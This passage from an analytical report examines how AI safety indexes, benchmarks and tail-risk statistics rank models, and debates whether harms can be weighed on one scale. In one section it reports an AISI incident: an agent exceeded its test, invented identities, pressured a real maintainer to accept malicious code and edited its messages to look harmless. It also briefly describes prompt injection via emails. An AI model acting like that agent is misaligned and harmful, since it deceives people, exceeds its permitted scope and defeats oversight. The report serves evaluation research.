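Most of the Index covers what companies do about risk, such as publishing a safety framework or letting outsiders test a model before release. Only one of its six domains, Current Harms, covers outcomes, and four of that domain's nine indicators are benchmark results. If a reviewer weights the nine indicators equally, the four benchmarks determine about 7 percent of the overall score. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reasonably concludes that the Index is more useful for judging how a supplier is run than for ranking products.

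Grading conduct has some advantages. A company that keeps its promises and protects staff who report problems may be safer with its next model, which no benchmark can test yet. Reviewers can also consider harm that benchmarks miss. The xAI and Google DeepMind models both averaged 0.87 on HELM Safety, but xAI got an F for Current Harms and Google DeepMind got a C. Reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used its Grok model to produce sexual images of children and to undress people in photographs. Meta's Muse Spark had no results on any of the four benchmarks, so Meta's D− in this domain rested entirely on other evidence, including the company's record on children's safety.

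But the list of domains also reflects the institute's view of what matters. Existential Safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, counts as much as Current Harms. The institute made it a separate domain because it considers the need for such plans pressing, and acknowledges that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address the subject. No company scored above D+ in Existential Safety. If a reader who thinks such AI is remote left the domain out, the averages of the top three companies would rise.

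Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and several panel members share its concerns. A panel with other views might well have graded missing plans for superhuman AI more leniently, though that doesn't make this panel's grades wrong.

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises open models, whose users can add whatever safety controls they need. One indicator does count against companies that release a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because users can then train the safeguards away, but another counts in their favour because users can run the model privately. Mistral also has no published safety framework and had the worst overall result on all four benchmarks, so the treatment of open models explains only part of its F. Its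 objection is stronger when applied to the benchmarks, which test its model without the controls that a careful customer might add.

### Unlike tests in one average

The Center for AI Safety tests models directly, so its dashboard avoids most of these disclosure problems, but it still has to combine very different quantities. The Future of Life Institute reproduced the dashboard's scores as of May 15, 2026, including these results for four models.

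| Test | What raises the score | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Grok 4.3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Red Teaming | Giving in to attacks that make an AI agent break its rules | 44.5 | 41.5 | 90.1 | 68.0 |
| Virology Capabilities Test, refusal set | Answering hazardous questions about viruses | 42.3 | 84.0 | 43.9 | 99.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, miscalibration | A gap between stated confidence and accuracy on academic questions | 28.1 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 50.3 |
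| MASK | Lying under pressure | 17.1 | 9.9 | 48.3 | 53.8 |
| Machiavelli | Deception in text-based games | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 55.7 |
| TextQuests Harm | Harmful actions in adventure games | 20.8 | 24.4 | 3.9 | 18.8 |
| Average | | 34.8 | 42.3 | 47.1 | 57.7 |

Equal weights mean that a model can make up for one more point of virology help by being one point less overconfident about exam questions. A virologist, like most people who thought about it, would probably reject that trade. But the virology test has more influence on the ranking than its equal weight suggests, because its scores range from 42 to 100 across the models tested, while Machiavelli scores range only from 52 to 66.

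The selection of tests is easier to defend than the weights. According to the Future of Life Institute, these tests measure traits that do not automatically improve as models become more capable. A developer therefore can't present a general gain in ability as a gain in safety. That is a good reason to include overconfidence, but it doesn't determine how much weight overconfidence should have relative to help with virology.

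The Center for AI Safety also interprets its average less cautiously than MLCommons does. In late 2025, it called Claude Opus 4.5 the safest frontier model based on an average score of 33.6. It would be more exact to say that the model had the lowest average on these six tests.

HELM Safety combines five tests. HarmBench contains harmful requests, including some about cybercrime and chemical or biological weapons. SimpleSafetyTests contains blunt requests about severe harms, and AnthropicRedTeam contains prompts that people wrote to provoke bad answers. BBQ is a multiple-choice test of social bias. XSTest measures how well a model balances harmlessness and helpfulness, so a model also loses points for refusing innocent questions. Two language models judge the answers on every test except BBQ, which HELM scores by exact match with the correct option.

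A model can have a high average despite a very bad result on one test. In scores that the Future of Life Institute (2025) retrieved in November 2025, xAI's Grok-4 scored 0.40 on HarmBench but at least 0.92 on each of the other tests, for an average of 0.84. The easiest tests contribute most to such an average. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests* page marks that test as saturated, meaning that top models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 prompts and HarmBench has 400, so when the tests are weighted equally, each blunt request in SimpleSafetyTests counts four times as much as a HarmBench request.

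HELM's version of HarmBench is also less demanding than the original. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, HELM sends each harmful request directly, whereas the original applies 16 attack methods to the requests. The AI Safety Index still lists HELM's version as a test of jailbreak resistance, so a reviewer could easily mistake its results for evidence of how well models resist determined attackers.

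In the May 2026 results, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rank depends on whether its score of 0.00 on BBQ is counted. Its average of 0.87 is correct only if that zero is left out. Counting it would lower the average to 0.70 and move Gemini from joint fourth to seventh of eight models. Leaving it out is probably right, since random guessing on BBQ's three options would score about 0.33 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.96. More likely, the model gave its answers in a form that the exact-match rule rejected. But Mistral's score of 0.14 is also worse than guessing, and it is counted. Without it, Mistral's average would rise from 0.67 to about 0.81.

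Including XSTest also puts usefulness into a safety score. DeepSeek's model averaged 0.80 and Z.ai's 0.81, but DeepSeek's lost points mainly on social bias and harmful requests, and Z.ai's mainly on XSTest. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from another centre at the university, reports that gains in safety can reduce accuracy and that no framework exists for managing such trade-offs. In an equal-weight average, a one-point gain on another benchmark still cancels a one-point loss on XSTest.

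### The dashboard's ranking under other weights

The dashboard's separate scores are public, so anyone can recalculate the ranking with different weights. A health ministry worried about engineered viruses might put half the weight on the virology test and a tenth on each of the others. A bank whose AI agents read strangers' emails might put half on Agent Red Teaming instead, since an instruction hidden in an email could make an agent leak customers' data. The table leaves out Alibaba's Qwen model, which has no result for Agent Red Teaming.

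| Model | Equal weights | Half on virology | Half on agent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.8 (1st) | 37.8 (1st) | 38.7 (1st) |
| GPT-5.5 | 42.3 (2nd) | 59.0 (3rd) | 42.0 (2nd) |
| Grok 4.3 | 47.1 (3rd) | 45.8 (2nd) | 64.3 (5th) |
| GLM 5.1 (Z.ai) | 54.5 (4th) | 72.1 (4th) | 63.0 (4th) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7 (5th) | 74.4 (5th) | 61.8 (3rd) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.2 (6th) | 76.1 (6th) | 72.5 (6th) |
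| Mistral Large 3 | 69.3 (7th) | 81.6 (7th) | 77.9 (7th) |

The top and bottom of the ranking change little when the weights change. GPT-5.5 beats Claude on three tests, but if a buyer raises the weight of one of them and divides the rest equally among the other tests, GPT-5.5 takes first place only when that weight passes about 59 percent for MASK, 71 percent for Machiavelli or 76 percent for Agent Red Teaming. Mistral's model beats DeepSeek's only on TextQuests Harm.

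The middle of the ranking changes much more with the weights. Grok ranks second for the ministry and fifth for the bank, because it answers fewer than half of the hazardous virology questions but most attacks on agents succeed against it. It overtakes GPT-5.5 once the virology test has a little over a quarter of the weight, compared with a sixth in the published average.

Qwen has no result for Agent Red Teaming, so the dashboard averages its other five tests, which gives 56.3 and fifth place among eight models. This is equivalent to assuming that Qwen would have scored 56.3 on the missing test. Any score above 64.5 would have put it behind Gemini, and only Claude and GPT-5.5 scored below 64.5 on that test. With DeepSeek's score of 90.9, Qwen would have come seventh.

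### Do readers see the category results?

All four publishers show their category results beside the total, which can answer much of this criticism. Few buyers have time to study 37 indicators, and a summary can lead them to the details. The Future of Life Institute also wants the grades to put pressure on companies through their reputations, which probably requires a result that fits in a headline. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that more than half of the companies now answer the survey, compared with little or no interest at first. However, the share that answered fell from five of eight companies for the December 2025 edition to five of nine for the next, and xAI stopped answering.

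News coverage sometimes omits the domain grades behind an overall grade. The Axios article gives overall grades for six companies and names existential safety as the weakest category, but it doesn't report any company's grade in a single domain. It says that xAI failed overall, but not that xAI's D for safety frameworks was higher than the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which both passed overall.

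Readers need numerical category scores to apply their own weights, and the dashboard and HELM Safety publish them. The AI Safety Index publishes only letter grades for its domains, and averaging Anthropic's six letter grades gives 2.55 instead of the official 2.66. The institute could publish the unrounded domain scores and the spread of the reviewers' grades without revealing who gave which grade.

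## What averages hide about rare, severe and concentrated harms

AILuminate, HELM Safety and the Center for AI Safety's dashboard all rely on averages. An average depends only on the total, so a hundred mild failures can give the same figure as one disaster, and a fault that annoys every user can give the same figure as one that ruins a few of them. Banks and insurers have the same problem with losses, and they also look at the tail of the distribution, which contains the rare, most severe outcomes.

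### Averaging only the worst cases

Suppose a tester sends 100 prompts to each of two systems and rates the harm in every answer. The first system scores 1 on every answer. The second scores 0 on 99 answers and 100 on the last. Both average 1. The worst five answers from the first system also average 1, but the worst five from the second average $(100+0+0+0+0)/5 = 20$.

These last two figures are examples of conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average harm among the worst cases, here the worst 5 percent. If a tester sorts the harms from $N$ prompts so that $x_{(1)}$ is the largest, and $q$ is the share of cases that counts as the tail, then

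$$\text{CVaR} = \frac{1}{qN} \sum_{i=1}^{qN} x_{(i)}$$

With $q = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and with $q = 1/N$ it is the score of the single worst answer. A tail of 5 percent is a common choice.

The choice of how many of the worst prompts to average over can make CVaR useless. In the example that runs through this report, models A and B each got 4,000 prompts, and A failed on 80 of them and B on 40. The worst 5 percent is 200 prompts, which includes every failure by either model. On a pass-or-fail count, A's CVaR is therefore $80/200 = 0.4$ and B's is $40/200 = 0.2$. Both are 20 times the model's average, so B still looks twice as safe. CVaR is always 20 times the average when fewer than 5 percent of prompts cause any harm.

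CVaR also needs severity ratings. Suppose an insult counts 1, a leak 5, a fraud answer 20 and a weapons answer 1,000. The worst 0.1 percent of answers, four for each model, then average 20 for A and 1,000 for B. But the ordinary average already rates A as safer at those weights, so the ranking depends more on the choice of 1,000 for a weapons answer than on the use of CVaR.

### SHARP's eleven models

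*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, January 2026) is the most direct attempt to score chatbots this way. It tested 11 language models on 901 prompts about socially sensitive subjects, including some prompts from BBQ, the bias test that HELM Safety also uses. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 judged each response without knowing which model had written it. They looked for bias, unfair treatment of groups, ethical problems, and unsound or misleading claims.

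Fixed formulas turn the judges' ratings into a score from 0 to 1 on each of these four dimensions. For bias, the number of groups affected gets 35 percent of the weight and the intensity 65 percent, before adjustments for explicit or overlapping bias. Abhishek and colleagues say openly that such coefficients express preferences and that other people could reasonably choose different ones. A further formula merges the three judges' scores and leans towards the harshest. The four results, $h_B$, $h_F$, $h_E$ and $h_K$, then go into one number:

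$$H = 1 - (1-h_B)(1-h_F)(1-h_E)(1-h_K)$$

The scores are ratings, and the paper describes the formula for $H$ as a working rule. If the scores were probabilities of independent failures, $H$ would be the chance of at least one failure. A response that scores 0.2 on all four dimensions gets $H = 1 - 0.8^4 = 0.59$, the same as one that scores 0.59 on bias and 0 on the other three.

Bad responses cluster just below $H = 1$, so the last step stretches the top of the scale with a logarithm, $L = -\ln(1-H)$. A tiny constant is added to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. An $H$ of 0.9 becomes 2.3, and 0.99 becomes 4.6. The table gives each model's mean $L$ over all prompts and its CVaR, the mean over the worst 5 percent. The last column uses these two values to estimate the share of a model's total $L$ that comes from those worst prompts.

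| Model | Mean | CVaR, worst 5% | Share of total from worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 3.868 | 35% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.589 | 3.895 | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.519 | 30% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.209 | 5.286 | 22% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.296 | 5.735 | 22% |
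| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 5.988 | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.968 | 7.934 | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 | 19% |

### Does the tail change the ranking?

Abhishek and colleagues write that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in tail exposure. They add that differences in conditional value at risk (CVaR) are substantially larger than differences in the mean.

Their own figures give little support to either claim. The mean and CVaR put the 11 models in the same order except for one adjacent pair, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which swap second and third place. The rank correlation is 0.99. Among models with similar means, no two come close to a twofold difference in CVaR. Every pair that does differ twofold in CVaR differs by a factor of at least 2.8 in the mean. The highest mean is nearly 14 times the lowest, while the highest CVaR is only five times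 the lowest. (In absolute terms CVaR does cover the wider range, but it is also the larger number for every model.)

The paper presents gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek Chat as a "decision flip", a case in which looking at the tail changes the choice. But they rank seventh and eighth on both mean and CVaR, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in their CVaRs includes zero. The pair that does swap places may also do so by chance, since the two means differ by 0.014 and each has a confidence interval about 0.12 wide.

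CVaR shows that Claude Sonnet 4.5's advantage over its nearest rivals is smaller on the worst responses than on average. Its mean harm is about a third of either rival's, but its CVaR is about half of theirs. Its harm is also more concentrated than that of Llama 3.1 405B. A twentieth of the prompts account for more than half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's total harm, but only about a fifth of Llama's. This concentration is useful to a developer, who could read all 46 of the worst responses in an afternoon and perhaps find what they have in common.

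The size of the gaps depends heavily on the logarithm, though. Before it is applied, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B have nearly equal CVaRs of 0.995 and 0.998 on a scale from 0 to 1. Afterward, they have 5.99 and 8.40. Abhishek and colleagues say their scores are meaningful only for ranking responses, so averaging them, whether over all prompts or the worst 5 percent, has the same weakness as averaging severity levels.

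None of this shows that averages are safe for a score that combines insults with weapons advice. SHARP's four dimensions are similar, and a biased response will often be unfair too. For each model, the average correlation between pairs of dimensions lies between 0.64 and 0.89. When harms rise and fall together, a model with a bad average will usually have a bad tail, so the two measures will rarely rank models differently. Models A and B rank in opposite orders because their insults and weapons answers do not rise and fall together, and SHARP's prompts contain no similar combination of harms.

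Abhishek and colleagues reply in part that the correlations fall to between 0.01 and 0.48 among the worst 5 percent of prompts, and they take this as support for treating the dimensions as roughly independent there. But choosing prompts by their total score itself lowers the correlations, because a prompt with a low score for bias can get into the worst 5 percent only if it scores high on something else.

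Two of the three judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the models tested, and one of them came first by a wide margin. The judges did not know which model wrote each answer, but a model may still prefer answers that resemble its own. Leaving out either of those two judges reverses the order of three of the 55 pairs of models. Replacing the mean with CVaR, a tail measure, reverses only one pair, so in this study the choice of judge affected the ranking more than the choice of measure.

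### What a test with no failures can rule out

The worst 5 percent is also a large share of answers when the harm is serious. Nobody would release a chatbot that gave usable weapons advice in one answer out of twenty, and for such harms testers mostly hope to see no failures.

Model A gave no weapons answers in 1,000 prompts. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the prompts are independent, the chance of that result is $(1-p)^{1000}$. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5 percent of the time is the upper limit at 95 percent confidence:

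$$(1-p)^{n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and for 1,000 prompts it gives a limit of 0.3 percent. If people made 100,000 such requests in a year, A's perfect record would be compatible with up to 300 weapons answers.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, July 2026) calculates how much a test that finds no failures should change someone's beliefs about a model's failure rate. It compares the hypothesis that the model fails at a certain rate with the hypothesis that it fails at half that rate. The table shows the results for someone who considers both equally likely before the test. The middle column uses a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

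| Higher failure rate | Probability of the higher rate after 520 clean prompts | Clean prompts needed if a wrong release costs 100 times as much as a needless delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7% | 914 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 44% | 9,203 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 49% | 92,096 |

At a rate of 1 in 100, the clean test is strong evidence, since it lowers the probability from 50 to 7 percent. At 1 in 10,000, it provides almost no evidence. Kaur concludes that benchmarks work well for frequent harms and that, for very rare ones, developers should stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is old, but developers still announce that a model produced no harmful outputs without saying what rate of harm the test rules out.

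Real tests provide weaker evidence than these figures imply because their prompts resemble one another. Testers often write a few dozen templates and fill them in many ways, and a model that refuses one version tends to refuse the rest. If 1,000 prompts come in families of ten and the results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, Kaur's rough correction divides the number of prompts by $1 + (10-1) \times 0.1 = 1.9$. The test then provides about as much information as 526 independent prompts, and the upper limit rises to nearly 0.6 percent. That limit applies only to the kind of prompt in the test, and people who want weapons advice may ask in ways that no tester thought of.

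### Looking for the tail on purpose

Testers can learn more from a skilled attacker than from sending more of the same prompts. Kaur imagines an attacker who succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. One failed attempt by this attacker gives as much evidence as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. These success rates are invented, and almost no developer reports real ones. To measure them, developers would have to try the attacks on a model already known to be unsafe.

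A second approach keeps the statistics but changes the sampling. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers much more readily. They collect answers from this unsafe version and count each harmful one according to how likely the original model was to write it:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)} \, h(x_i)$$

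Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $k$ answers, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the judge calls it harmful and 0 otherwise. If 100 of 500 answers are harmful and the original model was 2,000 times less likely to write each of them, the estimate is $\frac{100}{500} \times \frac{1}{2{,}000}$, or 1 in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain repetition to reach about the same estimates. But it needs access to the model's internals, so an outside tester could not use it on most commercial chatbots.

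In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare, severe answers using only a model's prompts and answers. Their method finds the prompts with the most severe results, searches nearby for worse ones, and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, four rounds reach results with a probability of $0.1^4$, or 1 in 10,000. They tested it on answers that were far too long or repeated themselves endlessly, which waste computing power but rarely hurt anyone. Because a program generates the prompts by converting random numbers into text, Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the probabilities as rates in actual use. The probabilities are meant for comparing models under the same artificial conditions.

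According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), such an estimate can miss a real failure if it is too low, or lead auditors to investigate a false alarm if it is too high. The paper proposes grading estimates with an adjustable penalty for each kind of error, so someone has to choose a weight here as well.

### One percent, a hundred times over

A small failure rate also looks different to someone who can keep trying. If each attempt fails with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in $k$ attempts is

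$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a model fails on 1 percent of attempts, the chance of at least one failure in 100 independent attempts is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63 percent. It passes 95 percent at about 300 attempts. This hardly matters for insults, because the hundredth insult does no more damage than the first and the average already counts them all. But a person who wants a recipe for a nerve agent needs only one that works, provided they can recognise it.

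Two models with the same average failure rate can pose very different risks when someone repeats a prompt. One model might fail 1 percent of the time on every prompt, while another always fails on 1 percent of prompts and never on the rest. A person who picks a prompt at random and repeats it 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one harmful answer from the first model and a 1 percent chance from the second. A benchmark that runs each prompt once cannot distinguish between them.

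Angell and colleagues tested this without jailbreaks, using 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. They first generated one answer to each request by choosing the most likely next word at every step, then sampled 10,000 answers to each request with some randomness.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one, 10,000 attempts |
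|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last four models differ widely in the third column, but a buyer who saw only the second would think they were about equally safe. Angell and colleagues also report that Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 until they had sampled about 1,000 answers per request, after which the order reversed. These are small models that anyone can download, so the figures provide little evidence about the largest commercial systems.

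With so many attempts, even rare false alarms by the judge could inflate the results. If it wrongly flagged just one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63 percent of the requests even if the model never gave a harmful one. The result for Olmo suggests that the judge is more accurate than that. If false alarms were equally likely on every request, at most about 2 in 100,000 of Olmo's answers could be false alarms, because a higher rate would have pushed its result above 17.9 percent. The judge could still make more mistakes on another model's answers, so the higher figures deserve some caution.

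Many users together can draw out a rare harmful answer, just as one persistent user can. A model that gives a harmful answer once in a million requests and gets a million requests a day will give one such answer a day on average. The chance of at least one is 63 percent on any day and 99.9 percent over a week.

### Harm concentrated on a few users

An overall failure rate of 1 percent can mean a rate of 10 percent for a tenth of users and zero for everyone else, because $0.1 \times 10\% + 0.9 \times 0\% = 1\%$. The affected users might write in a language for which the developer did little safety training, or they might have an eating disorder and ask a chatbot about dieting.

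| | Failure rate of 1% for everyone | Failure rate of 10% for a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 200 | 200 |
| Users with at least one failure | 182 | 88 |
| Failures per affected user | 1.1 | 2.3 |

Concentrating the same number of incidents on half as many people doubles how many each person experiences. Whether that makes things worse depends on the harm. A second leak of the same home address adds little to the first, so concentrated leaks may well be better than leaks spread across more people. Encouragement to starve probably does more damage each time it is repeated, so concentrating it looks much worse.

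A tester can calculate CVaR across users instead of across prompts. The average failure rate among the worst-off tenth of users is then 1 percent in the first case and 10 percent in the second. But this requires many conversations from each user, which developers have and outside testers usually don't. An outside tester can report results for separate groups, but a benchmark of 1,000 prompts might contain only 100 that resemble what one group writes. Even if the model fails on none of those 100, its true failure rate for that group could still be about 3 percent. Reporting by group also works only for the groups the tester thought to examine.

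SHARP's fairness score measures whether a single response treats groups unequally, so it does not show whether some groups of users get worse responses than others.

### The worst of nineteen actions

A count of every failure may still leave out most of what a reader would want to know. In August 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) described a cyber test in which AI agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 runs, an agent went beyond the simulation and took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions.

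| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

The overall rate of 8 percent describes none of these models well. It depends on how many times AISI ran each one, and more runs of Mythos 5 would have raised it. The five models with a clean record had 44 runs in total, so their true rate could still be nearly 7 percent, even assuming that all five behave alike.

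In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code. Without that run, the share of runs with unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests would have fallen only from 8.2 to 7.4 percent.

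The count of 19 depends on judgement. AISI says the actions were not separate incidents and came mainly from one sustained effort by one agent, so a different investigator might have counted five or fifty. The usual confidence intervals also assume that runs are independent, and these were not. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

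AISI found no evidence of any resulting real-world harm. A score that counts harms would therefore be zero, while one that counts hazards would be 19 and would give the attack on the project the same weight as the least serious hazard. Neither score reflects AISI's observation that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on an alert human.

AISI draws only cautious conclusions from so few events. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution, and AISI cannot yet say when the agent knew that its targets were real. The 8 percent figure does not indicate how often agents do such things in ordinary use. The description of the worst case still shows that a current model can carry out a sustained deception of this kind without anyone asking for it.

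### Where averages work well

For many harms, the average is the right measure. When a harm is frequent and limited in size, the total over many users is very close to the expected harm per user multiplied by the number of users.

Suppose a shop is choosing between two chatbots to handle refunds. The first makes a $10 mistake in 10 percent of conversations, and the second makes a $60 mistake in 1 percent.

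| | Average loss per conversation | CVaR, worst 5% | Loss over a million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chatbot | $1.00 | $10 | $1,000,000 |
| Second chatbot | $0.60 | $12 | $600,000 |

Minimising CVaR would mean choosing the first chatbot, which would cost customers an extra $400,000. With the second, no customer loses more than $60, and the shop can pay them back. Focusing on the worst cases here means accepting more total harm to avoid an outcome that isn't disastrous.

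The argument holds only if losses have a modest upper limit and do not all occur at once. It applies to a fault that leaks one customer's address at a time, but not to one that leaks the whole database in a day, even if the expected number of leaked addresses is the same. When no one can put a limit on the loss, as in Weitzman's argument about fat tails, expected harm may depend almost entirely on events that have never happened.

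In principle, expected harm includes rare disasters, provided that someone supplies their probability and severity. But the average in a test report includes only the failures that occurred during the test. If a model gives a harmful answer about weapons once in 50,000 requests, that failure adds nothing to the average in most tests of 1,000 prompts, so estimating its expected harm requires other evidence.

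Existing tests are also better at detecting changes in frequent harms than in rare ones. Kaur examined eight test suites and estimated how reliably each would detect that a new model fails half as often as an old one. At a failure rate of 8 percent, most suites were large enough to detect the improvement reliably. At 1 percent, none had an 80 percent chance of detecting it, which would require about 3,700 prompts for each model.

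Estimates of the tail tend to be noisier because they use less of the data. SHARP's CVaR depends on about 46 of each model's 901 responses. For Llama 3.1 405B, the 95 percent confidence interval for the mean extends about 7 percent either side of the estimate, while the interval for CVaR extends from 18 percent below to 21 percent above. For five of the 11 models, however, CVaR is the more precise of the two relative to its size. Still, comparing CVaRs distinguished 44 of the 55 pairs of models, while a comparison that used every prompt distinguished 48. Abhishek and colleagues therefore recommend using CVaR to sort models into broad tiers or exclude the worst, rather than to rank them all.

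Estimates of the worst responses quickly become less reliable as the tail gets thinner. In SHARP, the worst 0.1 percent is a single response per model, and a different sample of prompts would probably have produced a different one. A developer that tried to improve a score based on that response from one version to the next could spend months reacting to random variation.

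## Whether some harms cannot be put on one scale

Every score described so far, including an average over only the worst answers, requires somebody to decide how many leaked addresses are as bad as a death. Testers find that number hard to estimate. Some philosophers think it doesn't exist, and others think it would be wrong to use one. Ruth Chang observes in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013) that philosophers have used "incommensurable" to cover "a jumble of loosely related ideas". Three of those ideas matter for a safety score.

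| Claim | Everyday example | What it would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The harms have no common unit | One breakfast is clearly better than another, but nobody can say how much better | Adding the harms up |
| Nobody can rank the harms, even with all the facts | Neither of two careers is better, and they are not equally good | Saying which harm is worse |
| Trading one harm for the other is wrong | A father values his daughter above any sum of money and would not sell her | Letting less of one harm make up for more of the other |

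Harms are incommensurable if they have no common unit, and incomparable if nobody can rank them. The father in the last row easily ranks his daughter above the money. Someone who objects that "you can't put a price on a life" could mean any of the three, but only incomparability would leave a regulator unable to say which of two harms is worse.

Some things seem incomparable only because the question doesn't say in what respect to compare them. Chang holds that one thing is never simply better than another, only better in some respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the example of an act that promotes equality and one that promotes liberty. People may be unable to rank the two overall, but the second clearly does more for liberty. A tester who asks whether a leak or a biased answer is "less safe", without saying what safety includes, may be unable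 to answer for the same reason.

### Raz on friendship and money

Joseph Raz made the best-known argument that some goods are incomparable with money in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), where he used "incomparable" and "incommensurable" interchangeably. Suppose someone offers you a large sum to leave your spouse for a month. Most people would refuse and would be indignant at the suggestion that they might accept. Raz thought this reaction is part of what companionship is, and that a person who lacks it has some other kind of relationship.

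Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, reconstructs Raz's reasoning about friendship. Refusing to trade a friend for money expresses a high regard for the friend, so some belief about friendship and money must lie behind the refusal. Believing that friendship is worth less than money, or the same, would not express high regard. Nor would believing that it is worth more, according to Raz, because then people should be eager to buy friends, and they aren't. The only belief left is that the two are incomparable.

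Raz also noticed that people accept some trades indirectly that they would refuse if offered them outright. Many who would not take money to give up a friend would move away from one for a better-paid job. Most would turn down a lump sum for breathing in a carcinogen, yet many take a higher wage for work that exposes them to one. Economists use such wages to estimate the value of a statistical life, but on Raz's view a worker who accepts such a wage has not agreed to sell years of life for cash.

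Chang replies that a friend can surely believe that friendship is worth more than a dollar. Incomparability is also symmetrical, so believing that friendship and money are incomparable can't express a higher regard for either. The belief that friendship is vastly better than money would explain the refusal to trade one for the other at least as well. People also trade ordinary goods directly for precious things when they can, as Chang would happily give up a toaster oven to save a life.

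These replies seem right about ranking, but they mostly do not refute Raz's observation about trading. A person can think friendship is far better than money and still regard selling a friend as a betrayal. For a safety score, his argument therefore supports not letting a developer offset certain harms better than it supports the claim that nobody can say which harm is worse.

### Different ways of valuing

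Elizabeth Anderson, in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), argued that people value goods in different ways as well as by different amounts. They use a tool, respect a colleague, love a child and admire a painting. In a later essay, which Chang quotes, she argued that comparing the overall values of two goods makes sense only if the comparison has some practical use, and that the goods are otherwise incomparable. Ranking every artwork in the world, for example, would be pointless. Someone who could save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship would ask what she owes her mother and her friend, without working out which is worth more.

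Chang answers that nearly any comparison could become useful. A judge in a youth art contest may have to compare a piece of doggerel with some subway graffiti. A charity may have to choose between funding a Bach concerto and a Picasso exhibition, with artistic merit as one consideration among several. AI harms are probably comparable by Anderson's own test, because a safety team with ten engineers has to decide which fault to fix first. Anderson's example of the mother is harder to answer. The team might choose by asking what it owes to the people affected, such as confidentiality it has promised them, and never work out a total.

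The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a related argument in *Incommensurability and Valuation in Law* (1994). He argued that putting goods on a single metric can misrepresent how people think those goods should be valued, and that people can choose between goods and give reasons without one. He later ran the White House office that reviews the costs and benefits of federal rules, so he evidently did not think his argument ruled out pricing. Under his argument, officials may still need to respond differently to two harms with the same price. A company can settle a billing error with a refund, but someone who received a racist insult from its software may want an apology and a change to the software.

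### The small-improvement argument

Neither Raz's argument from friendship nor Anderson's from practical use shows that two harms cannot be ranked. The most influential argument for that conclusion starts with a choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist.

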